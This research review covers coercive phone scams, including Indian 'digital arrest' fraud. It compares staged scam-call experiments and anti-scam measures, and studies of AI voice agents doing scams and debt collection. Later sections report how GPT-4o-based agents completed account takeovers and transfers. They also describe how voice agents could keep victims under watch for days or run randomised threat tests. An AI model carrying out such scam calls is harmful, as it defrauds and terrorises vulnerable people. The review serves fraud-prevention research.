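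Robert and colleagues explain victims' fear using Technology Threat Avoidance Theory, which researchers developed to describe how computer users respond to dangers such as malware. In this theory, people weigh how severe a threat is, how likely it is to reach them, and whether they can do anything about it. A fake officer makes the threat seem more severe and likely by citing criminal charges and the victim's own identity documents, and uses legal jargon and deadlines to make the victim feel less able to respond. Paying then looks like the only way to make the threat stop. This is a plausible reading of the script, but Robert and colleagues do not test it, and it fits poorly with the Social Security complaints, where words of fear did not predict whether someone had paid. They also describe digital arrest as short, which the Ambala case was not.

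For *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 71 people in Chongqing, China, whom the police had registered as victims of phone or online fraud in early 2024. They built a three-stage model from 46 of the interviews, then checked it against the other 25 and found nothing new. In the first stage, "credulity priming", a familiar channel and a credible identity make the contact believable. In "affective manipulation", the scammer moves the victim to a private channel and raises hope or fear. In "behavioral dyscontrol", the victim keeps complying even as contradictions appear.

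The most useful finding for digital arrest is that many interviewees expected the matter to end, but the scammer then announced a new problem and demanded another transfer. The scammer told one of them that the earlier money would be returned only after three more transfers. By then the victim is paying partly to recover money already sent, and a scammer who has two weeks can repeat this many times.

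The model is based on half-hour phone interviews in which people recalled the fraud after they knew how it had ended. The cases included fake loans and online "tasks" as well as people posing as police officers. Huang and colleagues call the stages interpretive. They also surveyed people at a university in Chongqing and compared 409 students who had been defrauded with 409 respondents who had not. A higher gullibility score was associated with 2.6 times the odds of having been defrauded, and a stronger disposition to seek the truth with about half the odds. Difficulty managing emotions and weak self-control, the traits matching the two later stages, did not predict victimisation once the other measures were taken into account. Since the students answered the questionnaire after the fraud, the experience may have changed their answers.

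Someone can notice a contradiction in a scammer's story and carry on. *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2025), a review without new data, helps to explain this with an older distinction between overriding a first impression and rationalising it. Victims who sense that something is wrong may put their effort into finding a reason why the story still holds. Talking to somebody else makes that harder, because the other person has no stake in the story.

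### Plenty of time, and no chance to check

In a digital arrest, the callers stay on the line so that even over two weeks the victim has no chance to phone a court or ask a lawyer. The Social Security callers tried this too, but their victims had to go out to buy gift cards, which gave other people a chance to step in. The Ambala couple paid by bank transfer, which does not require talking to anyone. Digital arrest callers also order victims not to tell friends or relatives, and the open camera makes it risky to disobey.

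Constant contact also changes the victim's idea of what is normal. Someone who has reported to an "officer" for three days has, in effect, repeatedly agreed that the officer is real, and doubting it now means admitting that those three days were a mistake. This is Cialdini's commitment principle, which DeLiema and Witt did not find prominent in the shorter Social Security scam. It is unknown whether isolation, contact or sunk costs contributes most to compliance, since they always occur together in these cases.

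### Could a voice agent hold someone for days?

The calls in the Ambala case lasted two weeks. If the gang had kept one person watching the couple day and night, the fraud would have taken 336 hours of work and brought in about ₹31,000 ($350) an hour, easily enough to pay the callers. At the average loss per complaint in 2026, the same work would bring in less than ₹900 an hour, before the cost of laundering the money. Cheap automated calls would therefore add little to the largest frauds, but could make it worthwhile to hold people with modest savings on the line for long periods.

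Much of the work of keeping watch on a victim is simple. A voice agent could call every hour, ask where the victim is, repeat the warning about secrecy and answer questions at three in the morning. OpenAI's two-hour limit on a connected call would not prevent this, because the agent could save notes on the case and call again. Software can also forge a court order. But an agent that talks for days has more chances to contradict itself, and some victims of Social Security impersonation scams recognized the fraud when the "official" stopped sounding like one.

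The staged video is harder to automate. Showing a uniformed officer in a mock police station, or a hearing where a judge, a prosecutor and an investigator speak in turn, requires either people or convincing live synthetic video. A voice agent without video would also be unable to see whether the victim obeyed, like Milgram's experimenter when he gave orders by phone. At first, people would most likely perform the hearings while software made the routine calls between them. People would still have to supply the bank accounts.

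One proposal before the Indian court is a time-based "kill switch" that would cut off long audio and video calls. In August 2026 the judges told the government to study it and report on whether it would work, what safeguards it needs and what the alternatives are. Ending a call after, say, two hours could give the victim a chance to ring a relative. But the scammers could redial, and a voice agent could do so immediately, so the measure would need a pause before the next call or a warning on the screen. It would also interrupt long family calls and business meetings.

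### Restricting the victim's own account

Most bank measures in India focus on the accounts that receive the money. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has drafted rules for temporary holds aimed at mule accounts, whose holders often do not know that criminals are using them, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams*. Blocking one such account does little if the caller can give the victim another account number.

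Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, lets police officers order banks to restrict a customer's transfers, cash withdrawals and use of credit if the officers reasonably believe the customer is about to send money to a scammer. The police do not need the customer's consent. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. The customer can ask for access to money for living expenses and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. The government presented the orders as a last resort for people who still believe the caller after the police and their families have tried to convince them otherwise.

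The law suits digital arrest because it does not depend on the victim recognising the fraud. However, it lets an officer override an adult's decision about their own money without a court hearing first. An order could also make the scam more convincing if the caller has warned the victim that the authorities will freeze their accounts. The law's effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a restricted customer would otherwise have sent, and a determined victim may borrow the money from a friend.

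The police can use the power only if they hear about the case in time, and a victim who has obeyed the scammer's order to keep quiet will not tell them. A bank is better placed to notice, because it can see a retired customer make several large transfers to new accounts within days. Roy reports in *Digital arrest scams* that the Supreme Court has asked the Reserve Bank to consider adding checks for such transfers, called "velocity checks", to its rules on when banks must bear the loss.

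## Staged scam calls: which features changed what people did

Researchers can stage scam calls and change one feature at a time to find out which features make people comply, something victims' accounts cannot show.

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) tested ten recorded scam calls, based on more than 150 real phone scams, on 3,000 Arizona State University staff who did not know a study was under way. An autodialler rang their office phones during one working week in March 2017, with each version assigned to 300 randomly chosen people. The recording announced a problem or a windfall and told the listener to press 1 for an agent. Anyone who pressed 1 was asked to enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. For ethical reasons, the system logged only that the person had pressed a key, not which one. A recorded message then explained the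 experiment and asked whether the scam had been convincing.

Some people keyed in made-up digits, so Tu and colleagues counted someone as "possibly tricked" if they entered anything and did not say afterwards that the call had failed to convince them. They counted 111 people this way, or 3.7% of all the numbers dialled. Most calls went to voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the recording live must have been much higher.

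Testing every combination of features would have taken 384 versions of the call, so the researchers built one standard call and varied it. In the standard call, a synthetic male voice with an American accent announced a lawsuit by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from a Washington, DC number. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the feature made no difference, adjusted because the researchers ran seven tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

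| Feature changed | Less successful version | More successful version | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | IRS: 3 of 600 | University payroll office: 39 of 600 | below 0.001 |
| Area code | Washington, DC: 2 of 300 | Toll-free: 12 of 300 | 0.04 |
| Sex of the synthetic voice | Male: 2 of 300 | Female: 10 of 300 | 0.10 |
| Type of voice | Synthetic: 2 of 300 | Recorded human: 6 of 300 | 0.47 |
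| Motive | Reward: 19 of 600 | Fear: 23 of 600 | 0.53 |
| Displayed name | None: 21 of 300 | "W-2 Administration": 31 of 300 | 0.59 |
| Accent | Indian: 3 of 300 | American: 6 of 300 | 0.63 |

### The payroll office and the tax agency

Calls posing as the listener's own employer, a university, worked 13 times as often as calls posing as the IRS, but part of that gap may come from the phone number. The university calls in this comparison showed a local area code, while the IRS calls showed a Washington one. Another IRS version used the local code and tricked 6 of 300 people, while the university payroll call tricked 21 of 300. The payroll call was still three and a half times as successful, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

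The institution mattered mainly at the start of the call. Across all versions, 17.6% of the people dialled in the university calls pressed 1, compared with 4.7% in the IRS calls. Among those who pressed 1, similar shares went on to enter digits, 55% in the university calls and 62% in the IRS calls. In the loss formula, a familiar institution raised the share who engaged.

The survey answers suggest two explanations. Several people who believed the payroll call said they wanted to get paid, so the call concerned something they already expected. Ten of those who rejected an IRS call said the IRS does not make such calls. By 2017 the news media and the IRS had spent years warning about fake tax agents, so the IRS calls may have done badly because people knew about the scam rather than because the agency was distant. A government pretext that people had not yet heard of might have done better,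 and Social Security scam calls began to spread in 2018.

*A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, by Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, used live callers instead of a recording. The researchers recruited 186 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, gave each a $15 gift card, and told them to expect a scam call within three months. A man and two women made the calls from a real campus number, posing as staff of a university office and asking for one piece of personal information. Despite the warning, 58 students (31%) gave it.

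The callers all claimed to be from one of three offices at the students' own university, but their success varied widely by office. Callers from the "registrar", which handles course enrolment, got the information from 37 of 85 students (44%), and callers from the "IT office" got it from 18 of 51 (35%). Callers from the "parking office" succeeded with only 3 of 50 (6%), but they also asked for more sensitive information, and only 62% of the students they called owned or could use a car. After adjusting for the sensitivity of the information, Harris and colleagues still found that the odds of success were about three times as high for the registrar, and four times as high for the IT office, as for the parking office. Both estimates are rough because the study included only 186 calls.

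A familiar name therefore helps most when the story fits the person who answers. Tu and colleagues found such a story easily because the university's phone directory and payroll calendar were public. A scam operation could use a language model to collect the same details for thousands of employers and give each voice agent the right payroll date.

### The number on the screen

In their abstract, Tu and colleagues name faked caller ID as the factor that had a significant effect on whether people gave up their digits, but their tests support a narrower claim. They tested the number and the name shown on caller ID separately. The most successful of the ten calls displayed the name "W-2 Administration" (the W-2 is the form on which US employers report wages) and tricked 31 people. An otherwise identical call with no name tricked 21, and a gap of ten people could easily arise by chance. Most of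 the named call's success came from the payroll story.

The test of the name was also weak. The university's human resources department refused to let the researchers use its name, so they invented an office and had the phone service add it to the internal directory. Staff saw an official-looking label they didn't recognize. With 300 calls per version, the experiment could detect only large effects. The researchers would have needed more than 1,000 calls per version to reliably detect a difference between 7% and 10%.

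The effect of the area code was only just statistically significant. The call from a Washington number tricked 2 people, the one from a local number 6 and the one from a toll-free number 12. Tu and colleagues compared the highest of these with the lowest because the gap was greatest, and picking a pair this way makes a chance result more likely to look real. The result also depends on counting only the people who were tricked. If everyone who entered digits counts, the totals are 15 for the toll-free call and 6 for the Washington one, a difference that would no longer be significant after the same adjustment. The Washington call was also used in five of the seven tests, so if its count was low by chance, several other features would look more effective than they are.

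A displayed number can still matter to a victim. Three people who fell for the university calls said the number had looked like one of the university's, although none of the numbers belonged to it. In one Social Security complaint, the caller cited the faked number as proof of identity after the victim became suspicious. A recorded call of about a minute cannot test this tactic.

### Voice and fear

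The human recording tricked 6 people and the synthetic voice tricked 2. Counting everyone who entered digits, the totals were 8 and 6, which is almost no difference. Because a recording doesn't respond to the listener, the result also doesn't show how a synthetic voice would do in a conversation. The synthesiser dates from 2017, and *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) found that listeners rated some newer AI voices about as highly as human ones.

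Two people who rejected the call with an Indian accent mentioned the accent, but the experiment was too small to show whether the accent changed how many people complied.

The comparison of fear and reward is the most relevant to coercive scams, but it tested only mild fear. The IRS "fear" recording announced a lawsuit and a penalty. The university one told staff to update their tax details so that the office could process Friday's payroll, which many people would regard as a chore. The reward versions offered a tax refund that was about to expire and a performance bonus. The scores were close within each institution, at 2 against 1 for the IRS and 21 against 18 for the university. None of the recordings mentioned arrest, and urgency did not vary because all of them called themselves an urgent and final notice.

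Harris and colleagues came closer to testing a threat. For each office, they wrote three lead-ins to the request, most of them meant to frighten the student or build rapport. One caller said somebody had phoned to drop the student from every course, another said a parking fine was three months overdue, and a third went straight to the question after thanking the student. They do not report how often each wording worked. Other researchers could work it out from the published recordings and script numbers, but each wording was used in only about 20 calls.

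### What people will hand over

Students were far more willing to give some kinds of information than others.

| Information requested | Students who gave it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 33 of 44 | 75% |
| Postal address | 17 of 33 | 52% |
| Computer's IP address | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| Licence plate number | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| Social Security number | 1 of 58 | 2% |
| Driver's licence number | 0 of 17 | 0% |

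Email and postal addresses account for 50 of the 58 successes behind the overall 31% success rate. Anyone could usually find a student's email address in the public campus directory. For the four other items, the callers succeeded in 8 of 109 calls, or 7%. The rates for the two vehicle-related items are probably too low because callers asked for them only in the parking calls, which often made no sense to the student.

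Suspicion did not always stop people from complying. One student asked why the caller needed the IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network, but gave it later in the call.

Asking for part of a sensitive number seems to work much better than asking for all of it. Only one of 58 students gave a live caller their full Social Security number, while about 8% of the people dialled with the university recordings gave the last four digits, even though most of those calls reached voicemail. The two groups differed in other ways, notably that the students were expecting a scam. But two of the staff who fell for the payroll call said they went along with it partly because it asked for only four digits. Two others became suspicious because it didn't ask for the whole number, which a real payroll office would have needed.

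None of the researchers asked for money, which would be a much larger request than any in the table. The staged calls measure whether people engage and disclose something, but they don't directly measure what share would pay. Real callers often collect personal details first and demand money later, which exploits Cialdini's principle of commitment.

### Older people and an agency that did not exist

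Students and university staff are younger than the people who lose the most to impostors. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) reports a staged scam on 644 people in the Chicago area whose average age was 85.6. They had all agreed to yearly assessments as part of a long-running study of ageing but did not know about this experiment.

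In autumn 2021 the researchers sent each of the 644 people two letters from the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", an agency they had made up, and also emailed some of them. The letters warned of a possible breach of the person's account. A live caller then tried to reach each person twice, told those who answered about unusual activity on the file behind their Social Security and Medicare benefits, and asked whether they had authorised it. Of the 644 people, 186 answered and another 17 rang the number in the letter, so 203 spoke to the "agency".

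Yu and colleagues classed 97 of these as sceptical because they refused to cooperate, questioned the caller's intentions, asked what the agency was, or would not give information or allow a recording. They placed the other 106 in a "conversion" group, which included anyone who talked without such scepticism, confirmed that they had not changed their account, name or address, or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

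That definition is broad enough to include someone who only told the caller they had not moved house, so the narrower figures are more informative. Nearly three-quarters of the 106 gave personal information, or about 12% of the whole sample. Close to 5% of the sample, roughly 30 people, gave the four digits, which is about 15% of those who spoke to the caller.

People who rang the number in the letter were more likely to end up in the conversion group (12 of 17) than people who answered a call (94 of 186). As with pressing 1, ringing the number selected for people who already half believed the story, though 17 is a small sample.

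The clearest difference between the groups was that the conversion group was less aware of scams. It averaged 2.55 on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean less awareness, compared with 2.25 for the sceptics and 2.17 for people who never spoke to the caller. The gap is modest, less than half the typical variation between people, but it remained after the researchers excluded the 82 participants with dementia. The sceptics also knew more about finance, though that difference was no longer clear without the participants with dementia. Trust, loneliness and social network size did not differ between the groups. The result for trust fits Modic and Lea's student survey, in which trust in authority did not predict falling for scams.

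Everyone in the experiment heard the same story, so it shows how many older people will engage but not what makes them do so. Yu and colleagues think real scams would succeed more often because the callers name real agencies and apply pressure. The point about names is plausible, though the staged IRS calls did badly in Arizona. Pressure can also backfire, as it did in some of the Social Security calls.

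### How long a warning lasts

Scam awareness is easier to change than age or memory, and three experiments bear on whether a warning changes it. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, four students phoned 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Each caller said the researcher's computer was sending spam and asked them to download a program to fix it. Some departments had earlier received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify all requests.

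Of the 26 people who had no memory of a warning, 12 installed the program. Among those who remembered one, 1 of 11 installed it a week after the warning and 6 of 11 did so two weeks after. The groups are tiny, and the researchers sorted people by whether they remembered the material, not by whether their department had received it. People who remember a leaflet may already be more careful. Even so, if the warning's effect wore off after two weeks, that would explain why students at Irvine gave up information about as often when called one to two months after joining the study (30%) as when called two to three months after (32%). Harris and colleagues had no unwarned group, so they could not tell whether their warning had ever worked.

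In an earlier experiment, 31 people asked 118 employees in person for their office keys (Bullee, Montoya and colleagues, 2015, *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*). A prior warning cut the share who handed them over from 62.5% to 37%. Half of the visitors also used authority, which made no significant difference.

Knowing about a specific scam may protect people for longer than a general reminder to be careful. The Arizona staff who hung up on the fake IRS callers knew that the IRS does not make such calls, and many people who escaped the Social Security impostors relied on a similar rule. Such a rule protects only against callers impersonating the institution it names, and a scammer can impersonate another.

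### The features side by side

The table combines the staged calls with the complaints and cases. "Tested" means researchers varied the feature and compared what people did. "Observed" means the feature appears in real scams, with some sign that it affected victims. "Assumed" means callers use the feature, but we have no good evidence on whether it makes people comply over the phone.

| Feature | Status | Main evidence | Likely effect |
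|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar institution | Tested | Payroll office 21 of 300, IRS 6 of 300 from the same area code; registrar 44%, parking office 6% | Large if the story fits the listener |
| Displayed number | Tested | Toll-free 12 of 300, Washington 2 of 300; displayed name not significant | Probably some, size uncertain |
| Threat | Mild threats tested, arrest observed | Fear 23 of 600, reward 19 of 600; arrest mentioned in 312 of 600 Social Security complaints | Little for mild threats, unknown for arrest |
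| Voice | Tested | Human 6 of 300, synthetic 2 of 300 | Small or none in a recorded message |
| Urgency | Assumed | Present in all ten Arizona recordings, so never compared | Unknown |
| Isolation | Observed | Shop staff, relatives and police ended many Social Security scams; the Ambala couple, cut off from advice, paid for two weeks | Probably large in long scams |
| Size of request | Tested | Email address 75%, Social Security number 2% | Large; small requests succeed far more often |

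The evidence on urgency comes from email, and it conflicts. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes an experiment in which De Bona and Paci sent fake phishing emails and found that employees were more vulnerable to urgency than to authority. In another experiment in the survey, emails that combined authority with scarcity, the principle behind most deadlines, were the most likely to arouse suspicion. People can also wait before answering an email, whereas a caller can keep talking when they hesitate.

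There are good reasons to think isolation matters, but no staged call has kept people from talking to others. The nearest experiment is Rank and Jacobson's hospital study, where the nurses could consult colleagues but were also familiar with the drug, so it can't show the effect of consultation alone.

### Why no one has tested a threat of arrest

None of these experiments tested the threat of arrest, which defines the Social Security and digital arrest scams. A convincing threat could terrify people who had not agreed to take part, and asking for their agreement first would spoil the deception. Ethics boards have approved milder versions with difficulty. In Arizona, complaints led the board to halt the calls for about 12 hours while it reviewed them, even though the worst threat in the recordings was a lawsuit. Harris and colleagues impersonated only campus offices, noting that US law forbids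 impersonating government officers. Yu and colleagues invented an agency and avoided high-pressure tactics.

A newer experiment used a coercive script but gave up the deception. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, played 98 people in South Korea a call from a fake prosecutor, which they had modelled on recordings of real scams. They told the listeners beforehand that the caller might be a real prosecutor or a scammer, because they could not ethically reproduce a real scam call. Some listeners also received AI warnings. Those who got none rated their suspicion at five points in the call:

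| Stage of the call | Average suspicion |
|---|---|
| The prosecutor describes a case | 5.07 |
| The listener's alleged involvement | 4.80 |
| Setting up a recorded interview | 4.13 |
| Request for financial information | 5.23 |
| Notice of a summons | 4.43 |

Suspicion fell when the prosecutor set up a formal interview and was highest at the request for financial details. This fits the Irvine finding that people guard financial and identity information most closely, and it suggests that official procedure may reassure a listener. The differences are small for a group of about 30 people whose ratings varied widely. Because the listeners had nothing to lose, their ratings measure how believable they found the script, not what they would have done if they feared prison. The study by Heiding and colleagues has a similar limit, since its 4,100 participants judged recordings or transcripts instead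 of receiving calls.

Researchers have more freedom with email than with phone calls. For *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), 20 organisations sent their staff more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails with varying emotional content over a year. Employers whose staff had agreed to occasional tests could run a similar programme of phone calls. They could vary urgency and moderate threats such as account suspension, but could not use anything close to a threat of arrest.

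Researchers can also study recordings of real scams. The Korean National Police Agency has released calls by fake prosecutors, and Kim and colleagues drew on 571 cases. To learn whether threats work, researchers would also need the calls in which the target hung up. Even a complete set could mislead them, because callers choose when to threaten. In the Social Security complaints, the worst abuse came mostly after the victim had begun to refuse, so harsh threats would appear to fail simply because callers used them on the most reluctant people.

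Only random assignment would remove that problem, and criminals can do it without ethics approval. A scam operation using voice agents could randomly threaten arrest in half its calls and tell a milder story in the other half, then record who paid. Tu and colleagues compared area codes in a similar way.

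## Automated callers compared with human callers

A voice agent can run experiments on victims, or replace the people in a call centre, only if it can complete a scam call. Researchers have been testing this since 2024, mostly through role play or by asking people what they think of recordings. The best evidence from real calls comes from debt collection, which is legal but also involves pressing people for money by phone.

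### The first tests, in 2024

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) built voice agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could operate a web browser during the call. The researchers played victims who gave the agent what it asked for. They ran each of five scams five times and counted a run as a success only if it worked on the real website, for example if Bank of America transferred the money.

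| Scam | Successful runs | Length of successful call | Cost of successful call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a Gmail account | 3 of 5 | 112 seconds | $0.28 |
| Taking over an Instagram account | 2 of 5 | 77 seconds | $0.19 |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | 2 of 5 | 122 seconds | $0.12 |
| Fake IRS agent demanding a gift card | 1 of 5 | 86 seconds | $0.17 |
| Bank transfer | 1 of 5 | 183 seconds | $2.51 |

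Misheard usernames and passwords caused many of the 16 failures, and the bank's complicated website caused others. The costs exclude failed runs. If a failed IRS call cost as much as a successful one, each success would cost about 85 cents.

Fang and colleagues deliberately left out persuasion, which is most of what a caller does in a coercive scam. Victims of the Social Security callers made the purchases and payments themselves, so the callers never needed to operate a website. The study therefore covers the clerical tasks involved in fraud, but not whether a frightened person would believe the software.

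Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested persuasion in voice phishing, or "vishing". Their system, ViKing, chained together Google's speech recognition, a GPT-4 model and synthetic voices from ElevenLabs. They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company and answer three calls. Two of the callers made harmless requests. The other posed as a business partner, an IT technician or a personnel officer, and asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number. The information was fictional, and the participants did not know that the callers were software.

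Each of four groups of 60 people received a different level of warning.

| Instructions to the participant | Gave the information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of what is confidential | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Scammers have already phoned this company, so protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) |

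In all, 124 people (52%) gave the information. Of the 116 who did not, 48 put the caller off, for instance by suggesting an email to the company's general address.

The experiment had no human callers, so it cannot show whether a person playing the same parts would have done better. Role play probably also raised compliance. Half of the 80 people whom ViKing asked for the fictional Social Security number gave it, whereas only 1 of the 58 students at Irvine gave a live caller a real one. None of the tested callers threatened anyone. The paper includes a sample character, an FBI agent who claims that the listener is under investigation, but Figueiredo and colleagues did not use it in the experiment.

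Afterwards, 82% of the participants said they had suspected an AI immediately or after a few exchanges. They answered after learning that the callers were software, so hindsight may have inflated that figure. If it is accurate, at least 81 people, a third of the total, quickly suspected a machine and still gave it the information. Someone can recognise an automated caller without concluding that the call is a scam, since many legitimate companies use them. Criminals have since built similar systems, including a kit that links commercial AI services into an automated fake bank representative, according to KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026).

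### What 4,100 people said they would do

Heiding and colleagues compared voices from six AI systems with human voices. They randomly assigned 4,100 people, a representative sample of US adults who use the internet, to 37 versions of a scam call. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript, then rated the caller and said whether they would comply. Four of the eight authors work at Meta, which makes one of the AI systems.

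Overall, 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure, and the rate depended heavily on the caller's story. The table compares the odds of complying for each story with the odds for a call about a Mastercard account. The odds are the share who would comply or were unsure, divided by the share who would not comply.

| Story | Odds relative to the Mastercard call |
|---|---|
| Gmail account support | No clear difference |
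| Request for a donation | About 3 times |
| Police and a grandmother | 3.1 times |
| Sister in distress, with a cloned voice | 5.33 times |

In the sister scenario, 36.1% of listeners would or might comply, which implies a rate of roughly 10% for the Mastercard call. The listeners presumably had to imagine that the cloned voice was their own sister's. The sister's story differed from all the others, so its higher rate does not show how much the cloned voice contributed.

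The police story is the only one of the five that involves an official, so it comes closest to an authority-impersonation scam. With a human voice, 24.1% would or might comply. But Heiding and colleagues class it with the appeals to empathy or personal connection because it also involves a grandmother. Worrying about a relative is different from believing there is a warrant for your own arrest, and the effect of the officer's authority can't be separated from that of the family tie in this scenario.

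Listeners rated the caller's persuasiveness, trustworthiness, emotional tone and resemblance to a human. The four ratings tended to rise and fall together, but persuasiveness predicted compliance best, whether or not the listener thought the caller was an AI. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the content and delivery of the message matter more than a perfect voice. The persuasiveness rating is weak evidence for this, because someone who has decided to comply is unlikely to call the caller unpersuasive, so the rating and the decision partly measure the same thing. The differences between scripts are better evidence, because the same AI voices read the Mastercard, Gmail and donation scripts, and the donation request did much better than the other two.

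Nobody in the study received a call or risked any money. Participants sat at a computer, judged a recording that could not respond to them, and said what they would do. Such answers can be badly wrong, as the 1966 hospital experiment with nurses showed. People may also agree to a hypothetical request that they would refuse in practice. The 16.5% is therefore not an estimate of the share of people who would pay, as used in the loss formula.

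### Telling a machine from a person

Heiding and colleagues also asked people whether the caller was human. Participants correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time, but they also mistook human voices for AI 54.2% to 75.7% of the time, depending on the recording. Most of their success with AI voices came from their readiness to call any voice artificial. Frequent AI users did no better than people who never used AI.

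*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) found much the same in a smaller test, in which 22 people listened to 16 clips of scam scripts, some read by people and some by software that imitated urgency, pauses and hesitation. Their accuracy in telling the two apart was close to chance, though they reported moderate to high confidence.

Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes an experiment in which telling people how good AI voices have become made them no better at distinguishing those voices from real ones. The messages did make listeners more cautious, so fewer of them mistook Scottish-sounding AI voices for real people. General caution may be enough to make someone ring an agency back, but it also makes people doubt real callers.

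An AI caller is probably harder to spot in a recording than on the phone, because a recording leaves out the timing of a conversation. When Figueiredo and colleagues asked what had given ViKing away, participants mentioned its unnatural speech most often, but also its slow replies and lack of emotion. Some complained that it had interrupted them, or had started talking when they paused to look something up. In three-quarters of the calls, ViKing took an average of 2.1 seconds or less to reply, which is slow for a conversation. Developers are working to remove both the delays and the interruptions.

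### Pressure by machine in debt collection

Lenders phone people every day to demand money they owe, so researchers can study pressure by phone without an extortion experiment, which no ethics board would approve. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a large Chinese online lender that uses both human and automated callers, with data on more than 22 million overdue debts from April 2021 onwards.

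The lender's software asked borrowers to pay within two hours. It warned them of worse credit records, more calls and tougher collection, and might mention telling their emergency contacts, who were usually parents or colleagues. It sorted each reply into one of seven types and answered accordingly, in a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as artificial.

Choi and colleagues compared software with human callers in two ways. For small debts, they used the lender's cutoff of 300 yuan (about $42) outstanding. Software handled almost every debt up to that limit, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day. Borrowers just below and just above the limit were otherwise much alike, so a jump in repayment there shows the effect of the caller. For larger debts, the lender ran a randomised experiment, assigning half of a random sample to human callers from the start and the other half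 to software until the fifth day and to people after that.

The table shows how much less the lender collected when software made the calls, in percentage points of the original overdue amount.

| Days overdue | Small debts, software throughout | Larger debts, software until day 5, then people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (first day of calls) | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | – | 12 |
| 10 | – | 2 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

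In the randomised experiment, software callers collected a third less than human callers on the first day and a quarter less over the first five days. Human callers then made up most of the difference, but never all of it. Borrowers who were first called by software were also one to two percentage points more likely to pay late in each of the next 12 months. Choi and colleagues found that the effect of other weak starts, such as a first call at the weekend or from an inexperienced employee, wore off within days.

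The first conversation with each borrower helps explain the gap. Borrowers hung up on the software within ten seconds about as rarely as they hung up on people, but the software's calls were shorter, averaging 28 seconds compared with 47. The software also got a promise to pay from 44% of borrowers, 21 percentage points fewer than human callers did, and those promises were less strongly associated with payment. Borrowers who had made a promise to a person were 25 points more likely to pay that day than borrowers who had not, compared with 13 points for promises to the software. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to a machine and less ashamed of breaking a promise to it.

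Human callers also phoned more often, but the longer intervals between the software's calls explain only about 1.7 points of its 9-point lag on the first day. Until April 2022, human callers had the further advantage of often ringing the borrower's emergency contacts within the first few days. The software lagged by 13.3 points before the lender stopped all such early calls and by 9.4 points afterwards.

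### What the debt calls imply for threats of arrest

These results come from real calls and real payments, so they are better evidence about pressure than the role plays. But the calls still differ from coercive scams in ways that could make the results either overstate or understate what would happen in a scam.

A fake police officer depends less on the victim's sense of obligation than a lender does. Someone who believes there is a warrant pays to avoid prison, and may not care about breaking a promise. Human collectors also gained an advantage by phoning relatives, but human scammers would not, because they want the relatives to know nothing. Both points suggest that the gap between automated and human callers would be smaller in scams than in debt collection.

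On the other hand, borrowers knew that they owed the money and that lenders use automated calls, so an artificial voice gave them no reason to doubt the debt. A caller claiming to be a police officer is hard to believe if the voice is obviously artificial, and some of the Social Security calls were recognizable as scams because the messages sounded robotic. Choi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Luo and others, in which software sold loan renewals as effectively as proficient human callers. Its success rate fell by 80% when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI.

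*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised experiments with a loan-collection firm that did not tell borrowers when the caller was an AI. The software outperformed human collectors by 49% to 94% when its emotional tone suited the case, meaning friendly to borrowers who were slightly late and negative towards those who were repeatedly late. Its lead was larger with negative emotions. When the instructed tone did not suit the case, the software did worse than people because it followed the instructions anyway.

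The two studies could be reconciled if borrowers in Choi's data could tell they were talking to a machine and borrowers in the emotion experiments did not notice. But the studies also differ in firm, software and instructions, so this is a guess. The finding on negative emotion is more worrying for coercion, because a caller posing as a stern officer needs the same tone, and software can keep it up indefinitely. Sternness alone may not be enough, though. The Social Security callers first frightened people and then reassured them, which a caller can do well only by noticing how the victim is reacting.

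### Tests of newer systems

The systems in these experiments are older than those available in late 2026. Choi and colleagues studied software from 2021 to 2023, when the lender's automated callers followed fixed scripts. The two 2024 studies used GPT-4 models, and Heiding and colleagues tested OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode. Developers can now build on GPT-Live. Upgrades do improve results, and the lender's best one raised the software's collections over five days by 3 points, or 8%. A wide gap with human callers still remained.

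*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tested whether newer systems respond to a caller's tone. GPT Realtime 2, Gemini Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni performed service jobs in which the caller's voice conflicted with the words. The instructions for a welfare call told the systems to pay attention to how the caller sounded, and a second version also told them not to rely on the words alone. The systems often remarked on the caller's crying but ended the call in all but one run.

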